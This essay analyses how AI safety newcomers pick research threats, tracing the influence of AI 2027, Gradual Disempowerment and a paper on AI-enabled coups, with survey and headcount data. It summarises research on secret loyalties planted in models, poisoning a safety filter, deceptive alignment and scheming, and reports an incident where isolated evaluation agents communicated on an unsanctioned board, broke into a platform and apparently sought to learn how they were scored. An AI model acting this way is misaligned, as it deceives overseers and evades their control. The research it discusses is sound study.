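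The more serious objection is that it makes sense to work where progress is possible. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* said that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is correctly prioritizing tractable problems. Critics also pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a determined newcomer could spend years on one that turns out to be irrelevant or hopeless. One compared the dispute to early work on language models, which many academics dismissed as shallow before it led to much more capable systems. Wentworth partly accepted the comparison, saying that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

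This objection is strong, and Wentworth acknowledges that under his selection model the easy problems may be the right ones. But the model predicts that newcomers will end up on tractable work even when they judge tractability poorly, so the field's concentration on such work is not evidence that it's the best choice.

Wentworth's argument is also about different ways of solving one problem, the alignment of superintelligent AI. To explain a preference for one *threat*, we have to ask which threats can be studied with quick experiments. Misaligned takeover now can, since within a summer fellows can train a model to sabotage code or hide its abilities and test whether a monitor catches it. Gradual disempowerment is much harder to study this way because its remedies are mostly political. Feasibility could therefore explain why so few technical fellows choose gradual disempowerment, even if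 *AI 2027* had no influence on them.

Feasibility doesn't explain the shortage of work on human takeover nearly as well. A team could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person and test whether auditors notice, much as teams already do with hidden goals. Yet the only summer 2025 poster on human takeover was a written scenario. A scenario about gradual disempowerment would take no longer to write than one about a coup or a rogue AI, so time limits can't fully explain the shortage of work on gradual disempowerment either. Something else must be involved, such as mentors' interests, stories, or a reasoned view that misaligned takeover is more dangerous.

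### Papers and jobs

Newcomers need results partly to get their next position. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. In the next cohort, over 60% still said so. That cohort seems to have focused more deliberately on publishable projects and changed direction less often.

One junior researcher, replying to *The Field of AI Alignment*, said that almost everyone at that stage has an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. A first good paper is worth having because it shows that someone can do the work. The researcher thought that newcomers who have one would often do better to spend time learning. The need to show progress on short grants had delayed the researcher's own change of approach.

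In the same discussion, a physics doctoral student wanted to contribute but had no lead except applying to MATS, and feared ending up on streetlight research. Some readers said MATS would be a good way to learn about the field and argue with people in it, even if the project was useless. Another replied that the programme would use up the student's motivation and surround them with pressure to do conventional work during and after the fellowship. Someone defending MATS valued its mentorship but agreed that fellows shouldn't feel pushed to write competitive grant applications so early, and supported giving some of them one or two years to explore.

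Job prospects may draw newcomers to certain threats as well as certain methods. Before a careers fair in winter 2023–24, 23 fellows named the organizations they most wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd's explanation was that most of the cohort already worked in areas where these companies had world-leading teams. But the hope of a job could also influence the choice of research, since a fellow who wants to join one of these companies has a reason to choose research that it does.

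Such a company has more obvious uses for someone who can catch a model misbehaving than for someone who studies how its chief executive might seize power or how to tax its revenue. Career incentives could therefore help explain the lack of work on human takeover, which feasibility does not explain. This is a guess, though, since a company might well value tools that detect secret loyalties as well as hidden goals.

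### What happens in other sciences

Scientists in other fields also tend to choose safe problems. In a 2015 paper, Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and mapped which chemicals researchers had studied together. Papers that introduced new chemicals or connections were rarer than those that explored known ones. They were also more likely to have a high impact, but the extra reward didn't make up for the greater risk of publishing nothing. Prize-winning scientists' careers suggested that people who take such risks are occasionally gambling on an extraordinary result.

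Newcomers are poorly placed to take risks. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and an ambitious one has a 20% chance of producing a paper five times as valuable. The ambitious project is better on average (0.2 × 5 = 1, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). But a newcomer who needs one paper to get a job will choose the safe project because it is more likely to produce one. A senior researcher who can run five independent ambitious projects has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one will produce a paper.

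The pressure to choose low-risk problems may be weaker in AI safety than in biomedicine, which has well-established journals and career paths. People in AI safety can publish a half-formed idea on a forum and get a response the same day, and some funders say they want unusual, risky projects. However, a three-month fellowship adds a time limit that most biomedical researchers don't face.

Feasibility only partly explains which problems scientists choose. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman argued in 1978 that researchers' theories and background assumptions largely determine which problems they consider worth studying and which seem uninteresting or even illegitimate. Scientists therefore compare feasibility only among the problems they already recognize.

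Stories help explain the choice alongside mentors, funders and feasibility. A newcomer who pictures the danger as an AI system that deceives its makers will see a test for deception as an obvious project and a study of tax policy as somebody else's job. The newcomer may then choose between the test and other technical projects on deception based on feasibility. Feasibility would not fully explain that choice, because the story had already narrowed the list.

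### How stories could work through mentors

Kidd's early choice of mentors is the clearest sign that a text can affect people who never read it. He told Into AI Safety that writing by the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano had influenced him massively during his own fellowship. He then chose mentors for new fellows largely from people whose work had impressed him. A fellow in that cohort could have ended up working on a problem because of an essay Kidd had read the year before.

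This was mostly research writing, though, and Kidd didn't say that a vivid risk narrative had persuaded him. For *AI 2027*, the best-documented case of this kind is still Eli Lifland's mentoring of three summer 2025 posters. The story could also affect how an advisor rates an oversight project or how much urgency a grant-maker feels, but there are no data on either. Experienced people may be harder to sway than newcomers because they already know the arguments.

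If stories do work this way, comparing the projects of story-recruited fellows with everyone else's will miss much of the effect. Suppose 60% of story-recruited fellows and 40% of the others want to work on AI takeover, and half of all available projects are about takeover. Suppose also that a fellow's final project depends half on their wishes and half on what is available, which is roughly what the 2023 survey would suggest if "somewhere in between" means half control. Then 55% of the story-recruited fellows work on takeover (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50%), compared with 45% of the others. The over-representation ratio is 55 ÷ 45, or about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for what fellows wanted.

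Suppose the mentors also read the story and raise the share of available projects that are about takeover from 50% to 70%. The figures become 65% and 55%, and their ratio falls to about 1.18. The story has drawn another ten percentage points of each group into takeover work, but the lower ratio makes its influence look smaller.

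## Whether research agendas moved after influential essays

Comparing individual newcomers will miss any influence that reaches them through mentors and funders. Another approach is to check whether research agendas, meaning the questions that papers, fellowship streams and funding calls take up, changed after a well-known essay. Three works from early 2025 make a useful comparison because they differ in vividness. *Gradual Disempowerment* (January), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, analyses a slow process with no villain. *AI 2027* (April) is a story about an AI takeover, with specific dates. A paper on AI-enabled coups (April), from the research organization Forethought, analyses a dramatic event but isn't built around a story. All three led to new work, but *AI 2027* doesn't seem to have led to the most research, despite its huge audience.

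### How to test for a shift

The simplest test is to count papers, streams and funding calls on a threat before and after an essay appears. The raw change is misleading because the whole field is growing. In an invented example, researchers publish 10 papers on a threat in 2023 and 15 in 2024. An essay about the threat comes out in January 2025, and they publish 30 papers that year. The count has doubled, but another year of 50% growth would have brought it to 22.5 anyway, so the earlier trend explains all but 7.5 of the papers.

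Something else may have sped up work on every threat at once. To allow for this, we can use similar topics that had no famous essay:

excess = papers after the essay − (papers before it × growth factor of similar topics)

Suppose the similar topics also grew by 50% in 2024 but by 80% in 2025, perhaps because better AI models made experiments easier. The expected count would then be 15 × 1.8 = 27, and the excess only 3. Counts of this size typically vary by about √27 ≈ 5 by chance, so an excess of 3 would be very weak evidence that the essay had an effect.

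Mentors have to propose a fellowship stream months before it starts, so a stream that begins a few weeks after an essay is unlikely to be a response to it. But some ideas take years to become research projects, and a test that covers only the first year after an essay would miss them.

Even a large excess doesn't show who influenced whom. New work that borrows an essay's particular concepts would be better evidence, especially if it comes from people outside the original authors' circle. Citations are weaker evidence because researchers often cite a famous paper to support work they had already planned.

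We can run this test only roughly for the three works using public records. MATS describes its current streams in detail, but its calls for earlier cohorts list only some of the organizations its mentors came from. We can still trace the research that built on each work and look for other explanations.

### Gradual disempowerment after January 2025

Kulveit and co-authors describe pressures that reinforce one another. A government might try to protect jobs from automation, but companies that profit from automation would use their wealth to change policy and public opinion, which would let them automate more and grow richer. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, they stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't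 be enough.

This gives a newcomer a problem but no obvious first step. To help, one of the co-authors listed ideas in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (May 2025), and thought a smart, motivated undergraduate could manage many of them.

The paper also led to a series of workshops. After the first, Duvenaud, another co-author, said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests still count (*David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2025). The second was scheduled for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, overlapping with the first day of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, 2025). Its draft programme included the economist Anton Korinek and a researcher from Anthropic. The organizers planned a third for May 2026 in Berkeley.

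Researchers writing on quite different subjects have also taken up the idea. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies it to armed forces and calls for exploratory work on a formal framework to define it clearly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to derive the same end state from a single AI system with the goal of promoting human welfare, whereas Kulveit and co-authors rely on competition among many systems. If human power to overrule the system hinders that goal, and the goal assigns little value to that power, the system's best strategy is to leave people with authority that has no force.

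At least one newcomer has contributed too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by a fellow of the mentored research programme MARS, argues that institutions may come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

A count of papers containing the words "gradual disempowerment" would still be a poor measure of the shift, because a paper can mention the scenario while studying a related but different problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, studies how people use AI models in practice, including whether someone who defers to a model ends up with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. It links this "situational" disempowerment to the scenario of Kulveit and co-authors, but treats theirs as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Research on the first kind may not teach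 us much about the second.

The count would also miss relevant work, because some of the people closest to the idea avoid using the term for their work. One co-author said they called their area "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" when encouraging others to work on it, although "gradual disempowerment" would often have been an easier label. Another researcher had predicted that people would misuse the term as a respectable-sounding reason to do safety work that wouldn't work on much more powerful systems.

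Fellowship streams are easier to trace. Three of the eight streams in MATS's autumn 2026 strategy and forecasting track took up themes of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud and his co-author Raymond Douglas led one of them, *Civilizational Alignment*. They invite fellows to study, for example, how states might decide which minds count as people with a right to representation, and how someone could exploit that decision by creating many such minds.

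The other two streams have looser ties to the paper. MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* describes a stream on economic disempowerment whose mentors wrote their own essay series on the subject, *The Intelligence Curse*. Among other things, they want an indicator of whether AI is permanently replacing human labour. The last stream lists gradual disempowerment as one of seven topics. So the paper clearly accounts for one stream and perhaps partly for the other two.

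A year earlier, at the end of the summer 2025 programme, only one of 63 posters was on gradual disempowerment. That figure is hard to compare with the three streams, because posters and streams are different units and MATS also grew over that period. Work on the topic probably did increase, from a very low base.

### *AI 2027* and its descendants

Eli Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* got much more attention than he had expected, at perhaps the 90th percentile of his forecast. Given that attention, he was disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario. Readers submitted alternative scenarios, but these were less exciting than the team had hoped. Many people focused on the year in the title.

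Lifland found some of the criticism useful. Two critics found problems in the forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones, and the team adjusted its model. This supports the idea that a precise scenario gives critics specific claims to check, although much of the correction concerned the timing of AI progress and not the threat.

Other writers have mostly summarized the story or placed it among other forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, retells it in an appendix. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as the most detailed public statement of the view that AI could soon speed up its own development. A newcomer might learn of the story through these works, but neither is a new research project on AI takeover.

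Forecasting is the research that most clearly grew out of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that AI was progressing at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's MATS fellows contributed to the newer forecasting model, and one of them, Steven Veld, developed his poster into a full scenario.

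The *AI 2027* team's own MATS stream, described in MATS's *AI Futures Project*, offers more scenario writing, tabletop exercises, a menu of policies for the period soon after AGI, and research for policymakers. None of these is a technical project on making AI systems safe. A reader who wanted to build a lie detector for Agent-4 would have to join another stream, such as one on interpretability or control, which would probably exist even without *AI 2027*.

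This makes the story's effect on takeover research hard to detect. Work on takeover was already common, so even a few dozen extra people might not change the list of streams. They would increase the number of applicants per place or fellows per stream, but MATS hasn't published either figure broken down by threat.

Lifland tentatively suggested that many people now entering AI safety because of *AI 2027* have a clearer picture of the threat than they would have had otherwise. This is plausible, but we would also expect newcomers to have a clear picture of one threat if the story were narrowing their choices, so both defenders and critics of the story could cite his remark.

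### From AI-enabled coups to secret loyalties

Forethought's paper argues that AI could let a few people seize power without others' cooperation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the host introduced Davidson, a co-author of the paper, by saying that people worried about AI catastrophe had often focused on misalignment, and that coups could be comparably important.

Of the routes to a coup in the paper, secret loyalties have had the clearest influence on technical research. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or organization (the "principal") and hidden this from users, operators and auditors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these loyalties by when they are active and what the model then does. A loyalty may switch on only after a trigger such as a password, or the model may constantly look for opportunities.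 Once active, the model may do one fixed thing, such as inserting a particular security flaw into code, or it may choose whatever would help the principal most.

Researchers can build the simplest kind today. In 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of open models, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with a realistic amount of information, who could test the models only from the outside, couldn't tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

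Joe Kwon and co-authors then published a paper that Forethought's newsletter gives as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They propose five directions for research:

1. build models with different kinds of secret loyalty, so that others can study them
2. test whether existing defences work on these models
3. find out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical
4. protect the monitoring systems themselves from tampering
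5. learn to detect and remove a loyalty after training

Fourth, an insider who can alter a model's training may also be able to alter the AI system that monitors it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter.

Kwon and Lamerton went on to lead the MATS stream on secret loyalties in the autumn 2026 cohort. According to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, fellows can either build disloyal models or test methods of catching them, which roughly match the first two directions on the list. The mentors want people with machine-learning engineering experience who can think like both an attacker and an auditor.

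Kwon had earlier worked on threat modelling with Forethought, so the idea seems to have reached the stream from the coups paper partly through someone who knew its source. A newcomer who joined the stream in September 2026 could easily have worked on human takeover without reading the coups paper. The route was similar to the one from *AI 2027* to Lifland's fellows, except that this one led to experiments.

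Funders also took up the topic. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* invited people who wanted to work on coups or extreme power concentration to ask for money, advice or operational help by 1 February 2026, even if they had no concrete project. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) followed, with a deadline of 2 July. It offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, and separate career funding for people moving into the area. Secret loyalties were one of its twelve priority areas.

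Longview's account of the problem closely resembles Forethought's, including loyal models, exclusive access to the best AI, and the replacement of people who could refuse. This resemblance is better evidence of influence than a citation would be, though people at the two organizations may have developed the ideas together.

Longview also says it lacks detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold. So at least one large funder backed work on this threat based on an account of the mechanisms, without waiting for a scenario like *AI 2027*.

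The call also partly covers gradual disempowerment. One priority area is governments whose revenue comes to depend on AI instead of their citizens. A project on that could count as a response to the coups paper, to Kulveit and co-authors, or to *The Intelligence Curse*, so counting grants by essay would involve many arbitrary decisions.

### Two works from 2019

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is a useful earlier case because it describes both a slow catastrophe and a sudden one. In the slow one, AI gets very good at achieving goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, but much less good at achieving what people actually want, such as preventing crime, and society gradually loses the ability to steer itself. In the sudden one, training happens to favour systems that seek influence. These systems behave well while that serves them, until a shock causes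 many of them to fail at once and humans can't recover.

Both halves of the essay had the same author, date and initial readers, so none of these can explain a difference in their later influence. The half about sudden failure is much closer to what newcomers now study, judging by the summer 2025 MATS posters. This could be because it is more dramatic, but it could also be because deceptive models are much easier to study with experiments than a slow change in society.

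Public attention doesn't always favour the dramatic half of an essay. Vox covered Christiano's essay under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." One researcher later complained that Christiano had played down things like robot armies and that Vox had played them down further.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, is far less vivid. It is a technical paper on what happens if training produces a model that pursues a goal, possibly different from the one its developers trained it on. Its most influential idea is "deceptive alignment", in which such a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed. According to the paper, this requires a model that cares about outcomes beyond the current round of training, understands that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expects the threat of modification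 to end eventually.

The idea took years to become a common subject for experiments. In 2024, Hubinger and another group of colleagues showed that hidden behaviours they had planted in language models could survive safety training. By autumn 2026, MATS had a stream on the "science of scheming", in which fellows would study deceptive alignment and related behaviour in leading AI systems. A before-and-after count that stopped in 2020 would have missed nearly all of this work.

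The concept also appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which Agent-4 hides its goals from its makers, much like the deceptively aligned model in the 2019 paper. Someone who reads it and then applies to study scheming is therefore following a line of research that helped shape the story.

### Experiments, better models and incidents

New experimental results, rather than essays, could plausibly explain why research agendas changed. The empirical track is the largest at MATS, and its topics in autumn 2026 included secret loyalties, scheming, reward hacking and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experiment, and it didn't need a story to become a research topic.

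Several of the results behind the secret-loyalties agenda came before the coups paper. By 2023, researchers had shown that poisoning web training data was practical and fairly cheap, and the experiment on hidden behaviours that survive safety training followed in 2024. Without these results, secret loyalties might have remained a passage in a paper about politics. But they gave no particular reason to worry about a chief executive planting a loyalty, rather than a foreign spy or the model itself. Forethought's contribution was probably a new problem to study with existing methods.

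Better models can change research agendas even without a standout result. A test for scheming is more informative if the model can carry out a long plan, and a study of how people defer to AI needs many people who use it for personal decisions. Improvements in models also affect how readers judge a forecast. Someone who becomes more worried because AI has developed partly as *AI 2027* described may be responding sensibly to events, even if they learned what to look for from the story.

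Incidents can have the same effect as essays. In July 2025, users found that the chatbot Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses this behavior to illustrate what hidden loyalty could look like in a product. The incident came three months after the coups paper and well before the MATS stream, so either the paper or the incident could have helped persuade people that the threat was realistic.

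The most dramatic incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A newcomer could find this real incident just as gripping as the scenario in *AI 2027*.

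The break-in came too late to explain the pattern of streams in autumn 2026. MATS (2026) set 7 June as the deadline for first-stage applications, and Longview's call closed at the start of July. The break-in could still have influenced what fellows did after they arrived on 28 September. In the Anthropic stream, for example, fellows hear project pitches at the start of the programme and have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences.

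The effect of stories will be even harder to isolate from the winter 2027 cohort onwards. If more applicants want to study AI agents that evade controls, *AI 2027* and the break-in could each explain the increase. An application form could ask about the two separately, but many people will have encountered both, and the story may be why the incident seemed so significant to them.

### When the shift comes before the essay

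An essay can also become influential because it describes a change that researchers are already making. For example, MATS (2025) opened applications for its summer cohort on 19 March, two weeks before *AI 2027* appeared, and already listed the AI Futures Project among its mentors' organizations. The three summer posters that Lifland mentored therefore came from an arrangement made before the scenario was published, although the finished scenario shaped what the fellows wrote.

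The AI Futures Project doesn't appear in the previous winter's call, which MATS (2024) opened in September 2024. That call's list of organizations ends with "and more", so the omission is only weak evidence that the group joined between the two calls, while it was preparing the scenario.

The coups paper may also have been part of an existing trend. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, launched grants to oppose and mitigate AI-driven power concentration, apparently in 2024. If that date is right, at least one funder was paying for work on this before Forethought published. Longview's later call would then partly continue that trend, though its emphasis on secret loyalties still looks like Forethought's influence.

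Gradual disempowerment has the longest history of the three. *The Veto Variable* names Christiano's influence-seeking story as its closest informal precursor on the training side. *Why do we need social singularity?* groups Kulveit and co-authors with three other 2025 accounts, by different authors, that combine steady progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. When several people publish similar ideas in the same year, they are probably responding to something in common, such as the rapid spread of AI into ordinary work. Kulveit and co-authors gave the idea a memorable name and a full argument, and may have sped up work that others would have done anyway.

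An essay can still be important even if existing research prompted it. Naming a problem helps scattered researchers find one another, and a funder can more easily write a call for a problem that is already defined. But we shouldn't credit the essay with all the work that came after it, since some of that work might have happened anyway.

### Vividness and uptake

The table ranks the five works roughly by vividness, which is a matter of judgement. The last column lists autumn 2026 MATS streams clearly linked to each work through its authors or main concept.

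| Work | Vividness | Main follow-up | Linked stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | High: characters, dates and a plot | Retellings, forecasts and more scenarios | AI Futures Project, whose mentors were at MATS before publication |
| AI-enabled coups | Medium: a dramatic event, analysed by mechanism | Experiments, a technical agenda and funding calls | Secret loyalties |
| *What failure looks like* | Medium: two sketches without dates | Later papers that develop its ideas | None with a clear link |
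| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Low: a slow process with no villain | Workshops and conceptual papers | Civilizational Alignment |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Low: definitions and technical argument | Experiments on hidden goals | Science of scheming |

Vividness does not predict research uptake in these cases. Each of the three 2025 works has one clearly linked stream, and the work that seems to have shaped technical research most is one of the two driest. At least one vivid work, *AI 2027*, did reach a large audience. Vividness might also affect how many people apply to study takeover in existing streams, but we can't tell from a list of streams.

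Newcomers could most easily turn ideas into technical projects when those ideas fitted existing methods. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* anticipates the objection that secret loyalties are nothing new because researchers have spent a decade on AI systems with hidden goals. That overlap helps newcomers, who can take a method for detecting a model's own hidden goal and try it on a goal that someone planted.

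The streams on gradual disempowerment need a different sort of person. Douglas and Duvenaud's ideal fellow is a polymath comfortable with both economic tools and human history. Drago and Laine want a strong background in economics, political theory, history or forecasting. Most MATS applicants choose the empirical track, so probably far more of them are looking for topics like secret loyalties than for topics like gradual disempowerment.

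Mentors also affect which problems newcomers choose. *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* were written by people who also took on fellows, and the coups paper's ideas reached MATS through someone who had worked with Forethought. An excellent essay whose author never mentors anyone may have a much smaller effect on what newcomers do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* may still have lost some support because it wasn't vivid. Soon after it came out, one sceptical reader asked for a simple, even caricatured, scenario in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems rather than with rich shareholders or dictators. The reader couldn't construct one and took that as a reason for doubt. A good story might have answered the objection or shown that a step was missing. The more gradual dangers do have at least one storyteller. Laine, who had already written a scenario called *A History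 of the Future*, has since become a mentor on this threat.

This evidence comes from five works that people still discuss. It leaves out essays that nobody followed up and vivid stories that failed to find readers. If most dry papers are forgotten while most vivid ones get at least some attention, vividness could matter a great deal without showing up in a comparison of famous works. A fairer test would take every essay on AI catastrophe published in a given year, have people rate each one's vividness without knowing what happened next, and count the projects that followed.

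## Which threats researchers consider neglected

In a February 2026 survey, most AI safety leaders wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the leaders on average wanted slightly less on misaligned AI takeover. Newcomers had been doing nearly the opposite, judging by the summer 2025 MATS posters. But whether human takeover is neglected also depends on how many people already work on it, and nobody has published a count of how many people work on each threat.

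### A measure of neglect

We can measure neglect by comparing the effort a threat gets with the effort people think it should get:

neglect ratio = share of effort a threat receives ÷ share respondents think it deserves

A ratio below 1 means that respondents would give the threat a larger share than it has. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical field of 100 researchers.

| Threat | Researchers now | Researchers that respondents would assign | Neglect ratio |
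|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Misuse | 25 | 15 | 1.67 |
| AI-enabled human takeover | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |

Human takeover has 5% of the researchers, but respondents would give it 20%, so it gets a quarter of the attention they think it deserves (a ratio of 0.25).

Both columns add up to 100, so the ratio can't be below 1 for every threat. Someone who thinks the whole field is far too small may want more people working on all five threats, and the ratio wouldn't reflect that. The ratio is also unreliable for threats that few people work on. If we knew only that between two and eight people worked on human takeover, its ratio could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4.

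### Headcounts by research area

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has the most detailed estimates of effort, with a rough number of full-time-equivalent workers for most of the research agendas it covers. The review spans the year to November 2025.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ |
| Safeguards that block harmful behaviour during use | 100+ |
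| Evaluations of deception | 30–80 |
| Evaluations of scheming | 30–60 |
| Evaluations of weapons knowledge | 10–50 |
| Control of possibly hostile models | 5–50 |
| "Aligned to who?" | 5–15 |
| "Aligning what?" | 5–10 |

The last two agendas are the closest to gradual disempowerment. "Aligning what?" covers aligning institutions, markets and cultures as well as individual AI systems. "Aligned to who?" covers building AI that respects the different values people hold, and the catalogue lists the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* under this agenda. Most of the people in these two rows are probably working on something else, so even 5 to 15 would be a poor estimate of how many work on gradual disempowerment.

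Adding up rows doesn't work either, because the same person can appear in several. Four agendas are largely about AI systems that mislead their overseers: the evaluations of scheming and deception in the table, and two others, tests of whether a model knows its situation (30–70 people) and tests of whether it deliberately underperforms (10–50). If the same people worked on all four, there could be as few as 30. If nobody worked on more than one, there could be as many as 60 + 80 + 70 + 50 = 260. Technical AI safety organizations had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, so these agendas could account for between 5% and 43% of that total.

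*Methodology* also explains that the catalogue leaves out misuse, policy and strategy, and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Much of the work on human takeover and gradual disempowerment is about policy or strategy, so the catalogue would miss it. The catalogue still includes some work on misuse, such as the tests of weapons knowledge.

The individual estimates are rough too, since the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. One researcher, replying to the previous year's edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2024*, corrected the estimate for his own agenda from "1–10" people to 2. An error of that size would hardly affect the neglect ratio for interpretability, but it could change a small threat's ratio by a factor of several.

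A count of staff at AI safety organizations gives a total of about 1,100 for 2025, including the 600 technical workers and about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. But the count puts each organization in a single category, so all 40 people it attributes to Anthropic's technical safety work come under interpretability. It also lists 10 technical staff at one research centre, where a member said there were about 18. Someone at another centre said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks.

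The two sources also give different numbers for the big companies. The staff count lists 85 technical safety workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The catalogue estimates that more than 500 people, most of them at AI companies, work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means training models step by step to behave better. Much of the gap probably comes from whether ordinary work on making a product behave is counted as safety research. If that work counts, interpretability and evaluations are a much smaller part of the field than they seem.

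### What AI safety leaders wanted in 2026

The leaders' survey took place before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work. Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

Respondents said whether people working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. They answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

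| Risk or field | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures (making the future go well if humanity survives) | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 leaders surveyed (73%) wanted more or much more work on human takeover, which had an average score of +0.78. The average for misaligned takeover, −0.14, is too close to zero to show a clear preference. If answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the standard error would be 1 ÷ √59 ≈ 0.13, which puts −0.14 about one standard error below zero and +0.78 six above it. The leaders may well have been content with the amount of work on misaligned takeover.

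That average also combines opposing views from respondents with different AGI timelines. The survey asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who answered 2032 or earlier leaned toward more resources for misaligned takeover, while those who gave a later year leaned substantially toward fewer.

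This suggests that a story's dates, as well as its plot, could influence priorities. A newcomer who takes the dates in *AI 2027* as a forecast will expect AGI even sooner than most of these leaders did, and may therefore give misaligned takeover more weight. But people who already worry about takeover could also find early dates more plausible. People who expected AGI earlier also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

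Respondents could then choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had chosen three sub-fields at random, about 21% of respondents would have chosen each one.

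A low score for technical research here could mean that leaders considered it vital but already well supplied with people. One respondent wrote that all of the risks deserved much more support, and that their answers therefore mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

These answers cover only the second half of the neglect ratio, and they show only whether respondents wanted more or less effort on each threat. A respondent who wanted more effort on human takeover might have meant going from a dozen people to two dozen, or moving a fifth of the field to it. To calculate a ratio, the organizers would have had to ask what percentage of total effort each threat should get. The written results don't mention gradual disempowerment by name, although some respondents discussed what permanent disempowerment would mean.

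### Did the memos shape the answers?

Attendees could read one another's memos before the summit, and several popular memos argued for more work on human takeover. A critic of the published results saw this as an echo chamber. The critic said the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by the group's most central members, and then presented the poll as the view of leaders across the field. The critic guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

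The organizer who replied agreed that the agenda and some popular memos emphasized human takeover, and that some people answered after reading them. But the organizers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks of AI that does what its owners want got many votes, while some recommended memos got fewer. The organizer also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data.

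If the survey form recorded when each person answered, the organizers could compare answers given before the memos circulated with those given after. If the score for human takeover was just as high before, that would mean reading the memos at the summit made little difference. The same ideas may still have reached people earlier, since the paper on AI-enabled coups had come out ten months before the summit.

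The choice of guests is harder to correct for. Another commenter named five groups that the summit's typical outlook represented poorly, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. A different guest list might have produced quite different priorities.

The critic also thought the question was ambiguous about whether the budget was growing or fixed. Some respondents may have assumed it was growing and voted for more of nearly everything, while others may have assumed it was fixed, so that more for one risk meant less for another. Two people who wanted the same allocation could then give misaligned takeover a 0 and a −1. This might largely explain the slightly negative average.

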